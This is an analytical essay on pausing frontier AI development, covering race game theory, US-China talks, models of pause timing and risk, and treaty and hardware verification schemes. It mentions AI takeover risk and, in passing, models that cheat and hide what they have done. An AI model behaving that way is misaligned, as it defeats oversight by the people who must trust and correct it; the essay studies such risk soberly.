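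The researchers saw a serious danger but did not conclude that the world should slow down much. Fear of losing to a rival cannot explain this, because they were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Many may have thought that the likely benefits outweighed the risk, since 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Others may have doubted that extra time would help.

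Polls of the public have found more support for restraint. About 60 percent of Americans backed the call for a six-month pause in 2023, and 64 percent later agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues take both figures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such measures and employs two members of the team, though they say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the second figure. It is easy to agree that a dangerous technology should be safe first, but people might answer differently if pollsters mentioned that waiting might delay cures, that the stock market might fall or that China might carry on.

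In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The 64 percent did not necessarily support a pause, but no government could claim that it was racing because the public wanted more speed.

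## Whether rivals can stop racing

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies said they would rather go more slowly. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and that Amodei replied, "I would prefer that." Asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis said, "I think so." Both men insisted that they could not slow down alone. Amodei's reason was that an agreement among rivals to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

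If the rivals could not have agreed to stop, they were trapped, and the race was not a folly. Whether they could have agreed depends on what each would have gained by stopping and what each believed the others would do.

### A race between two players

Suppose that two rivals can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 50 points. If one races alone, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both race, neither pulls ahead, so each gets 50 again. But any racing brings a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If p is 20 percent, each player can expect these scores:

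| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The player pauses** | 50 | 16 |
| **The player races** | 64 | 40 |

Each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Both therefore race and expect 40 points each, although they could have had 50 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because a player certain that the rival would pause would still do better by racing. The players would need an agreement with a penalty for breaking it.

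Racing against a paused rival is worth 80 × (1 − p), which falls below the 50 each player gets when both pause once p is above 37.5 percent. Above that level of danger, each player prefers to pause if the other does. If the other races, racing is still better, because pausing would not remove the danger the other has already created. The game now has two equilibria, both pausing and both racing, in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

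Whether a player should pause now depends on how likely the rival is to pause too. If p is 40 percent, that likelihood must be at least 90 percent. If p is 50 percent, 60 percent is enough. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have some reason to be more hopeful about an agreement, provided their rivals share the fear.

### How far two companies would go

Real companies decide repeatedly whether to keep improving their technology. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each improve their technology at a steady speed until they stop for good. A company's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. While either company is still advancing the frontier, a disaster could wipe out both companies' profits forever, and the risk depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both stop, the danger ends and they keep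 earning profits from their existing technology.

Consider a company that is level with its rival and expects the rival to stand still. A little more development would raise all its future profits by some percentage but might destroy them all. Let g(t) be the rate at which development at time t raises its profits, and λ(t) the rate at which disaster strikes. The company stops once

g(t) ≤ λ(t).

If another year of work would raise profits by 20 percent, the company keeps going until the risk of disaster is roughly 20 percent a year. This rule assumes that a disaster costs the company only its profits. An executive who also wanted to avoid dying or killing other people would stop earlier.

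When both companies are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, neither races beyond this point. A company left racing alone there would choose to stop. Each therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too, and both prefer that to racing on.

Fudenberg and Koh also find a lower limit, where a company would stop if its rival had made no progress. Competition usually pushes the technology past that point, because getting ahead is worth more when the rival is strong. In one of their numerical examples, the risk at the upper limit is nearly twice the risk at the lower one. The companies either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different times before reaching it.

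So rivals can sometimes stop racing even without a treaty. But this result holds only if each company sees immediately that the other has stopped and is sure that the other is rational.

### Seeing a rival stop, and believing it will

If a company stops and its rival learns of this late, the company loses ground in the meantime and still faces the danger the rival is creating. If the delay is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium in which each company continues because the other does, and disaster is eventually certain. The companies could still stop if each expected the other to stop.

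Under some further conditions, faster news prevents an endless race, but each company would still prefer to stop second. Both may therefore race past the upper limit while each waits for the other to stop first. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as news gets faster.

Slow news can sustain endless racing only if the delay is surprisingly long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing leads to disaster after one year on average, if we read their unit of time as a year. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Racing is so dangerous in this example that even a small chance that the rival will stop too makes stopping worthwhile.

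Distrust does more harm. Suppose that each company thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the result depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, neither company ever stops.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational companies may both stop at once or may race forever. They can stop together, but neither is willing to go first.
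- Above about 17 percent, going first can pay, and endless racing between rational companies becomes less likely as trust grows. If each gives the other an even chance of being rational, the probability is at most about 4 percent.

A modest improvement in monitoring can prevent rivals from stopping, even when a larger one would let them stop. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for confirmation would mean years of extra danger. If the news arrives somewhat sooner, waiting is less dangerous, so each company prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, and neither does. Only when the delay falls below about seven months is it worthwhile to stop first, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

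This is a reason to be cautious about half-finished monitoring, but not a strong argument against monitoring. In this example, the perverse effect appears only if each side's trust in the other is between about 7 and 12 percent. Governments that trusted each other more than that would benefit from faster news. How to provide it is part of the problem of enforcing a pause.

Information poses a different danger in an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, developers each choose how much safety to give up for speed. As Roussel and colleagues explain, competition leads the developers to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely. A developer who learns that a rival is just ahead may take less care in order to catch up. The two models are compatible because knowing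 that a rival has stopped is different from knowing how far it has got. Inspectors who could confirm a halt without revealing how good the halted AI systems were would avoid much of the danger in the older model.

### Four situations for two countries

Countries are rarely equal, so Roussel and colleagues consider a leader and a laggard. Each government can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause and add no risk. Its best choice depends on the size of the lead, how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Depending on these factors, four situations can result.

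| Situation | What the countries do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | A catastrophe seems so costly that racing is not worth it for either |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a shared pause but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader fears catastrophe, while the laggard fears it less and sees a chance to overtake |

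Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model already contained something like the first two. The others appear when governments choose between racing and pausing outright, and when they can regard a catastrophe as worse than losing to a rival. Preemption is most likely when the countries are almost level. A pause becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither side is sure sprinting would succeed. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are still limited but becoming more common as fear of losing control grows.

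The 15 percent is an assumption informed by surveys. It lies between typical estimates of about 5 percent for extinction and an older survey's 31 percent for "bad or extremely bad" outcomes. The 31 percent includes outcomes much milder than losing control of superintelligence, so it only weakly supports choosing 15 percent.

How bad each side thinks a catastrophe would be matters at least as much as its probability. At a 15 percent risk, the two-player example is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is worth 68 points and a shared pause 50. But the example scores a catastrophe at zero, only 20 points worse than coming second, and few people would consider the death of everyone they know only slightly worse than living under a rival's lead. If a catastrophe counts as −120 instead, racing alone at a 15 percent risk is worth 0.85 × 80 − 0.15 × 120, or 50, the same as a shared pause.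 At any higher risk, each player would be willing to stop if the other did.

### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace thinks people infer too much from the fact that companies and countries are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines several cities, each racing to haul a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't mean that winning is in any city's interest.

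Grace made a similar argument in a 2023 essay for TIME. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. Grace compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that somebody clumsier might sprint first.

The two-player example helps show when Grace is right. So far, it has assumed that a second racer adds no danger, so a player who sees the rival racing might as well race too. Suppose instead that each racer has a separate chance p of causing a catastrophe. A player can then make everyone safer by stopping alone. The table gives the level of p above which each player would stop.

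| Score for a catastrophe | Does a second racer add danger? | Would stop if the rival did | Would stop even if the rival raced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 37.5% | Never |
| 0 | Yes | 37.5% | 60% |
| −120 | No | 15% | Never |
| −120 | Yes | 15% | About 18% |

If a catastrophe is very bad and each racer adds its own danger, trust is the main problem only when the risk is between 15 and 18 percent. Above that, racing is a mistake even for a selfish player whose rival will not stop. Someone who accepted these scores and Kokotajlo's level of worry should not need a treaty to stop.

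It is hard to know how much danger a second racer adds. If two companies make different mistakes, each adds its own chance of disaster. But if nobody knows how to align superintelligence, as MIRI believes, the first company to build one may doom everyone, and a second would hardly matter. The Trojan horse comparison has the same difficulty, because soldiers hidden in a neighbouring city's horse might conquer every city, including those that left their own horses outside.

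Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if a second company near the frontier adds much to the danger, its departure could encourage the first to continue for longer, because the race would be safer.

Grace's argument is strongest against companies that present their own interests as everyone's. As the TIME essay points out, whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters a lot to the investors and researchers involved. In the two-player game, a company's executives might score winning at 80, while the public would score it at 55. At a 20 percent risk, racing alone would then be worth only 44 to the public, less than a shared pause. The companies can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even when racing is a mistake from the public's point of view.

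### Pauses that can end, and danger that remains

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a company that stops can never start again, which is very unlike the pauses people have proposed. If companies can resume, the upper limit no longer holds. A threat to resume could deter rivals from cheating and support a much earlier stop. But it could also keep both companies racing, because neither would believe the other had stopped for good.

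The model also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. That may be false if existing AI models are already dangerous, particularly if some are open-weight and nobody can recall them. Fudenberg and Koh show that companies would then respond to how quickly the risk was growing, not to how high it was. A company facing a severe but steady risk would have little future left to protect, so it would race for longer. A government that already thought disaster likely might reason the same way, which makes it less likely that fear alone will make rivals stop.

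All these models also assume that the players roughly agree about the danger. If one side thinks p is 50 percent and the other thinks it is 1 percent, the second will race even if it is rational and trusts the first completely. The first may then conclude that its rival is the type that never stops.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

President Trump's public position resembles that of a player who thinks p is close to zero. He said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China on AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. That would make the rivals nearly level, which is when the temptation to race is greatest in Roussel and colleagues' model.

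China's first response to the calls for a slowdown was hostile. Amodei had written in his September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Beijing called this fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

This was not a refusal to slow down, because nobody had offered China a shared slowdown on equal terms. Amodei's plan would have kept American export controls on chips while the two countries negotiated. A Chinese official could reasonably have read it as a request that China stay behind.

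The two governments were meanwhile preparing a more modest measure, an AI incident alert system. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip controls out of the discussion. By the end of President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the countries had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

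Xi has sounded more worried about AI than Trump did. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. Xi's remark is vague enough to be compatible with racing. Still, the contrast gives no clear reason to think that Xi, rather than Trump, is the type that never stops racing.

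In November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

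An incident channel could help by alerting both governments to the same alarming failures, which might bring their estimates of the danger closer together. That depends on honest reporting, and each government may be tempted to hide an incident that would embarrass it or reveal how advanced its models are. Even with honest reporting, the channel would not tell either country whether the other had stopped training, which is the information that matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

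### Must authoritarian states not be first?

Amodei's main geopolitical reason for rejecting a halt is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. Leavy (2026) takes the same fear further in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objecting even to the slowdown Amodei wants and agreeing with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. Military power also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies, and a slightly better model may not outweigh them. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything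 else.

Expecting AI to be more powerful makes a Chinese victory look more frightening, but it also makes an American one look less safe. Amodei can answer that careful developers could control even very powerful AI, and that he trusts democracies more to use it well. MIRI disputes the first claim.

Even if Amodei is right about authoritarian states, his argument counts mainly against stopping alone. If coming second in the two-player example is worth nothing instead of 20 points, a shared pause is still worth 50, but it requires more trust. At a 50 percent risk, each player must be about 71 percent confident that the other will pause, up from 60 percent. Fear of Chinese domination is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence that China has stopped, but not to reject a pause that China verifiably joined.

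The defence that rivals made stopping impossible is weaker because nobody has tested it. An American president who never proposed a shared limit could not fairly say afterwards that China had refused one. China accepted the American proposal for an alert system within a week. This is only weak evidence that it would accept a slowdown, because reporting accidents is a much smaller concession than limiting training. But it does show that China will make agreements about AI while the two countries compete, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that China wanted the talks to continue.

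## What extra time would buy

An agreement to stop racing would achieve little if nobody used the time well. Amodei says the pause proposed in 2023 had this problem, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are well worth studying, although he still opposes a halt.

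### What people would do with the time

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that help people develop AI safely. Safety progress is learning how to build more capable systems safely, risk evaluation is tracking how dangerous development has become, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back. A pause is a form of restraint that makes the outcome safer mainly by giving people time for safety progress, risk evaluation, and work outside the laboratory.

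Alignment research is the work that most needs strong models. Researchers can learn more about deception from a system that deceives people than from one that can't. A pause would leave them plenty to study, since METR's short investigation of the Hugging Face break-in left many questions open. But some faults may appear only in stronger models, and researchers could not observe those during a pause. If Pachocki is right that researchers will probably need more powerful AI to work out how models generalise, alignment research might slow long before it was finished.

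Testing a model takes time, since an afternoon of tests can't show how an agent behaves after a month of work. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, points out that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in short tests, including problems with how they behave in large groups or over long tasks.

Improving security takes staff and time more than better models. Westover (2026) observes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that security is also urgent before anyone builds a dangerous system, because thieves could steal a company's algorithms and use them elsewhere. A pause would help only if companies moved people to security, as Anthropic did.

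Law and public debate can progress without stronger models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the American government could already order companies to slow down with almost no preparation, but that preparation would make the order cheaper and more effective. Officials could use the extra time to learn how to measure capabilities and to arrange audits of how companies use their computers. Voters could use it to decide how much risk they would accept.

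### The danger ahead and the danger of standing still

A pause can also reduce safety somewhat, because existing models may do harm in the meantime. The economist Li Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares that risk with the risk that extra research could prevent. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts with the first AI to fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. Like the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of permanently losing control of AI.

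The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a certain capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes. A pause stops the step hazard while the state hazard continues to build up.

Meanwhile, safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. Let A be the danger still ahead, w the danger from standing still for a month, and m the rate at which safety research reduces later danger each month. A short delay is worth taking if

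mA > w.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent risk means an H of about 1.386. At the start of the takeoff period, a month of research prevents a fraction m = 0.086 of the hazard ahead, which lowers H by about 0.119. Pausing for that month adds only 0.002, since the first model is not yet very dangerous. A one-month pause therefore lowers the risk from 75 to about 72 percent. A year's pause lowers it to 40 percent, or to 15 percent if the company uses its capability researchers' compute for safety during that year.

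Three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, when models are strongest. Late in the period, from about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development is left to make safer. Westover similarly argues that drivers who plan to brake only near a cliff may have weaker brakes than they think, even if they know where the edge is.

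The fall from 75 to 40 percent is an assumption. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's guess about what a strict safety regime could achieve, then set the productivity of safety research to match. Nobody has measured that productivity, but the case for an early pause would hold even if it were much lower. With Gan's other figures, a one-month pause at the start is worth taking if research removes more than about 0.17 percent of later danger, roughly a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. This calculation counts only the danger from AI and leaves out the people in Bostrom's timing model who die of other causes while they wait.

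Slowing down can increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that leaves only 7.7 percent of compute for capability research raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with much older models raises it by 16.8 points. In both cases, people live with dangerous systems for longer and learn nothing that makes the next ones safer.

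Bostrom would rather pause late, because he expects safety research to go faster once researchers have stronger AI models. Gan's model supports this only weakly. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time for a year's pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn early also stops being useful for later AI models, the best time is just after month nine. Even then, waiting until month nine instead of pausing at once lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent. For a government unsure of the right moment, starting early is a much smaller gamble than waiting until month 17.

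### How more computing power changes the answer

Companies would probably keep adding chips during a pause. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a company that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much and can do research about twice as fast. This makes the pause more attractive, because the company moves through the later stages faster and spends less time with dangerous models. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 percent even if nobody learns anything from it. If the pause begins after about month 13, the danger of waiting outweighs this benefit.

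Relying on this result would be unwise because it assumes that a leap in capability is no more dangerous when a company makes it quickly. Gan notes that a pause could backfire if that assumption is wrong.

A company could use the extra compute more safely by keeping capability research at its old pace. With four times as much compute, it could repeat its original path using an eighth of its computers instead of half. If it put all its compute into safety for a year, then resumed capability research at the old pace and gave everything left over to safety, the risk would fall to 2 percent. But customers would get no service for 30 months, which no company would willingly accept. A less disruptive version, with seven and a half months of learning, would leave an 8 percent risk. Customers would still lose about half the value of the service they would have had over the first two years.

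Some of this benefit comes from doing more safety research rather than from delaying AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving compute from customers to safety early in the takeoff while capability research continues on schedule. This reduces the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts with the lower estimate. With the same limit on lost customer service, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. Companies could therefore reduce the risk considerably without slowing down, although a 51 percent risk would still be intolerable.

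### How much delay each measure would bring

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much several measures would delay dangerous AI. Lifland gives the estimates for the waiting period Amodei proposed, the shorter one Anthropic adopted, and Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. Dean and Larsen give the estimate for limiting compute.

| Measure | What it delays | Typical estimate |
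|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
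| Cap of 15% on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | 1 year |

Delaying one pretraining run achieves so little because other research continues. Staff can keep improving algorithms and reinforcement learning, and the run can use their discoveries when it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even a week would be little to gain from a six-week pause.

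A 60-day wait applied to every new model can delay the later milestone by more than 60 days. During each wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind. But their research is still slower, so the next model arrives later and its own wait starts later. These delays accumulate, and they grow as progress speeds up, because a two-month-old model is further behind when models are improving quickly.

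Capping compute has a larger effect because it slows nearly all capability research at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If a company cut the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66 to 15 percent and its labor stayed the same, progress would fall to about half its former speed. The real effect would probably be larger, since AI researchers need compute too. Tadepalli also thinks AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, not the 80 percent that METR suggested, because the company also greatly increased its research compute. That strengthens the case for limiting compute.

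*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests using both. A compute cap would slow research immediately, while a deployment lag would do more over the longer term.

If Gan's figures are right and these delays came as a pause at the start of the takeoff period, four weeks would lower a 75 percent risk to roughly 72 percent, four months would lower it to roughly 63 percent, and three days would hardly change it. These estimates overstate the benefit of the waiting period, because some of its delay would come late, when dangerous models already existed. Dean and Larsen think that even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

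All the delay estimates are very uncertain. Lifland gives the middle values of wide ranges and generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock got similar results, a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently support Lifland's.

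Changing a single assumption can shift the model's forecasts a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to automate AI research fully in 2027, though they warn that their modelling may contain errors. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a variant of the model in which AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a gain on a test is valuable in the real world. This moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay far longer than any waiting period in the table.

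Another model assumes that progress depends more heavily on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that if compute grows half as fast, so will the length of the tasks AI can complete. But it excludes the possibility of AI rapidly improving its own software without more compute, which is what the AI Futures Project fears most.

Even a short delay might matter if the danger is close. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. On that timetable, a four-month delay would add a lot to the time available, though probably much less than the open-ended pause Christiano wants.

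### The objections of 2023

Many of the objections to a pause are older than these estimates. In September 2023, six months after the open letter, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Belrose thought that alignment researchers need to test their ideas on real models, and that they had achieved little before good language models existed. In Belrose's view, a pause would deprive them of better models, allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards, and shift development to countries and companies that cared less about safety.

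The first of these objections was strongest when Belrose made it, and Amodei largely concedes it for 2023 in his remark about bacteria. It is weaker now that researchers have models that cheat, cooperate and hide what they have done. The same argument could be made every year, since next year's models will often be better to study, but it justifies building them only if what researchers learn from stronger models outweighs the danger of creating them.

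A pause on training would leave safety researchers with today's models, but a pause that also covered research could hurt them more. Many experiments that make a model safer also make it more useful, and a strict rule might forbid them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest setting aside compute for safety research and requiring companies to publish the code and results. Auditors would not have to decide which experiments counted as safety research, and a company would have less reason to pass off capability research as safety work if its rivals could read it.

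### Would progress simply catch up?

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that such a jump can happen only if companies can quickly catch up with where they would otherwise have been, and if the pause ends suddenly or companies find a way around it.

Companies are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause. They learn from each large training run how to do the next, so skipping several would make the next one harder. Progress in AI also speeds up further progress, because better AI brings in revenue, attracts researchers and helps them with their work, and companies would lose some of those benefits during a pause. Governments could reduce the danger further by raising the limit gradually, so that no large jump was ever legal.

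The overhang objection is also hard to combine with wolajacy's fear that a pause would cause an AI winter. If investors lost interest and stopped buying chips, the overhang would be smaller, and if they kept buying, a winter would be less likely. Chips would still get cheaper over time, so both dangers would remain, but a critic should not give both full weight.

Better algorithms can also accumulate during a pause. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading language models and concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically. If governments stopped large training runs but allowed research, companies could save up better methods and use them all in the first run afterwards. This is why annawang's version of the waiting period lets training continue and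 restricts only the use of new models.

A pause on research would mostly prevent this second kind of overhang, but chips could still accumulate. Anyone worried about a sudden jump therefore has a reason to prefer a broad pause to one that covers only training, if governments could enforce it.

### Losing the lead, or pausing too soon

A leading company or country that stops alone may use up the lead it will need later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, though he is more sympathetic to adjusting its speed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that nobody can know in advance when extra time will be most valuable. Pausing too early would stop AI when safety work achieves less, and might leave less time in the critical period. The essay recommends measures that governments can adjust,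 such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

Gan's finding that an early pause is usually best does not fully answer this, because the model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and does not cover stopping a year or two earlier. But adjustable restrictions also have a weakness, since somebody must notice in time that they need tightening.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Americans worry too much about losing a few months. In Parrack's view, the main US advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, which becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. By Tadepalli's formula, a country with nine times the compute and equal labor progresses about 2.7 times as fast. But American companies divide their compute among themselves, and China might pool its own. The advantage would also shrink if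 export controls failed.

Stopping research as well as training would give up more of the lead, because rivals could keep making discoveries. But it would also leave rivals less to steal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to take. If both countries stopped, the leader would keep its lead, although the gap might still narrow during the pause.

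### If less careful developers carry on

Belrose's worry about less careful developers applies to both kinds of pause. AI Impacts agrees that rules in one country favor companies elsewhere, and that American companies might try to move abroad. A ban on research could make this worse by giving ambitious researchers a reason to leave.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) suspected that people treated a rule as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, and a delay as worthless if it could not last forever. Rules and delays can be worthwhile even if their effects are limited. Grace also saw a double standard in people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI because it looked difficult. In November 2026, Grace added that badly designed rules would often just slow AI unintentionally, a much smaller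 mistake than failing to stop something dangerous.

That reply is strongest when the developers who carry on are some way behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. An American pause might therefore keep frontier AI from advancing for about a year even if China refused to join. Whether the pause made people safer would depend on whether Chinese developers used what American safety researchers had learned, so the Americans would have good reason to publish their findings.

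## How a pause would be enforced and ended

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each would want proof that the other had stopped. The most detailed plan for this is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The two countries would lead the agreement and press others to join. They would also need to decide how to end the pause, but that question has received much less attention than how to start one.

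### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. Countries would ban runs above 10^24 and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The developer would have to show its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to agree in writing. The inspectors would also check that the run used only methods on an approved list. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely. To stop people from greatly improving existing models, the draft limits further training of them to 10^23 operations.

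These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Each government would keep a register of these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

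Companies could still run existing models, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could require slow cables between chips, because training (at least with 2025 methods) needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

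Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after just over four years, a training run at the 10^24 limit would match what took 10^26 operations at the start. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade inspection. Governments would enforce this through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

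A country that suspected a hidden project could request a "challenge inspection", which the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. That is a serious weakness, although both countries would keep monitoring each other with satellites and spies.

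Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which gives them a reason to join. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the project. The treaty's wording is broad enough to include sabotage or military force. Such measures might work against a small country but could start a war with a nuclear power.

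### A limit built into the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on hardware. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is a co-author. Chips would either have a built-in cap on operations or need a licence to keep working, and they could join only clusters of a fixed size. A global register would track the chips, and sellers would check who was buying them. Governments would limit chip exports and production.

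The team compares this to taxation, in which employers withhold most of the tax from wages and auditors look for cheating afterwards. Hardware that blocks forbidden training runs works like withholding, because it prevents most violations before an inspector has to find them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions a stronger version, in which countries would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development by refusing to provide them.

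Much of this hardware does not exist yet. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that controls able to withstand government tampering would take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips would then take another year or two. A pause that began in 2027 would have to depend on inspectors at first.

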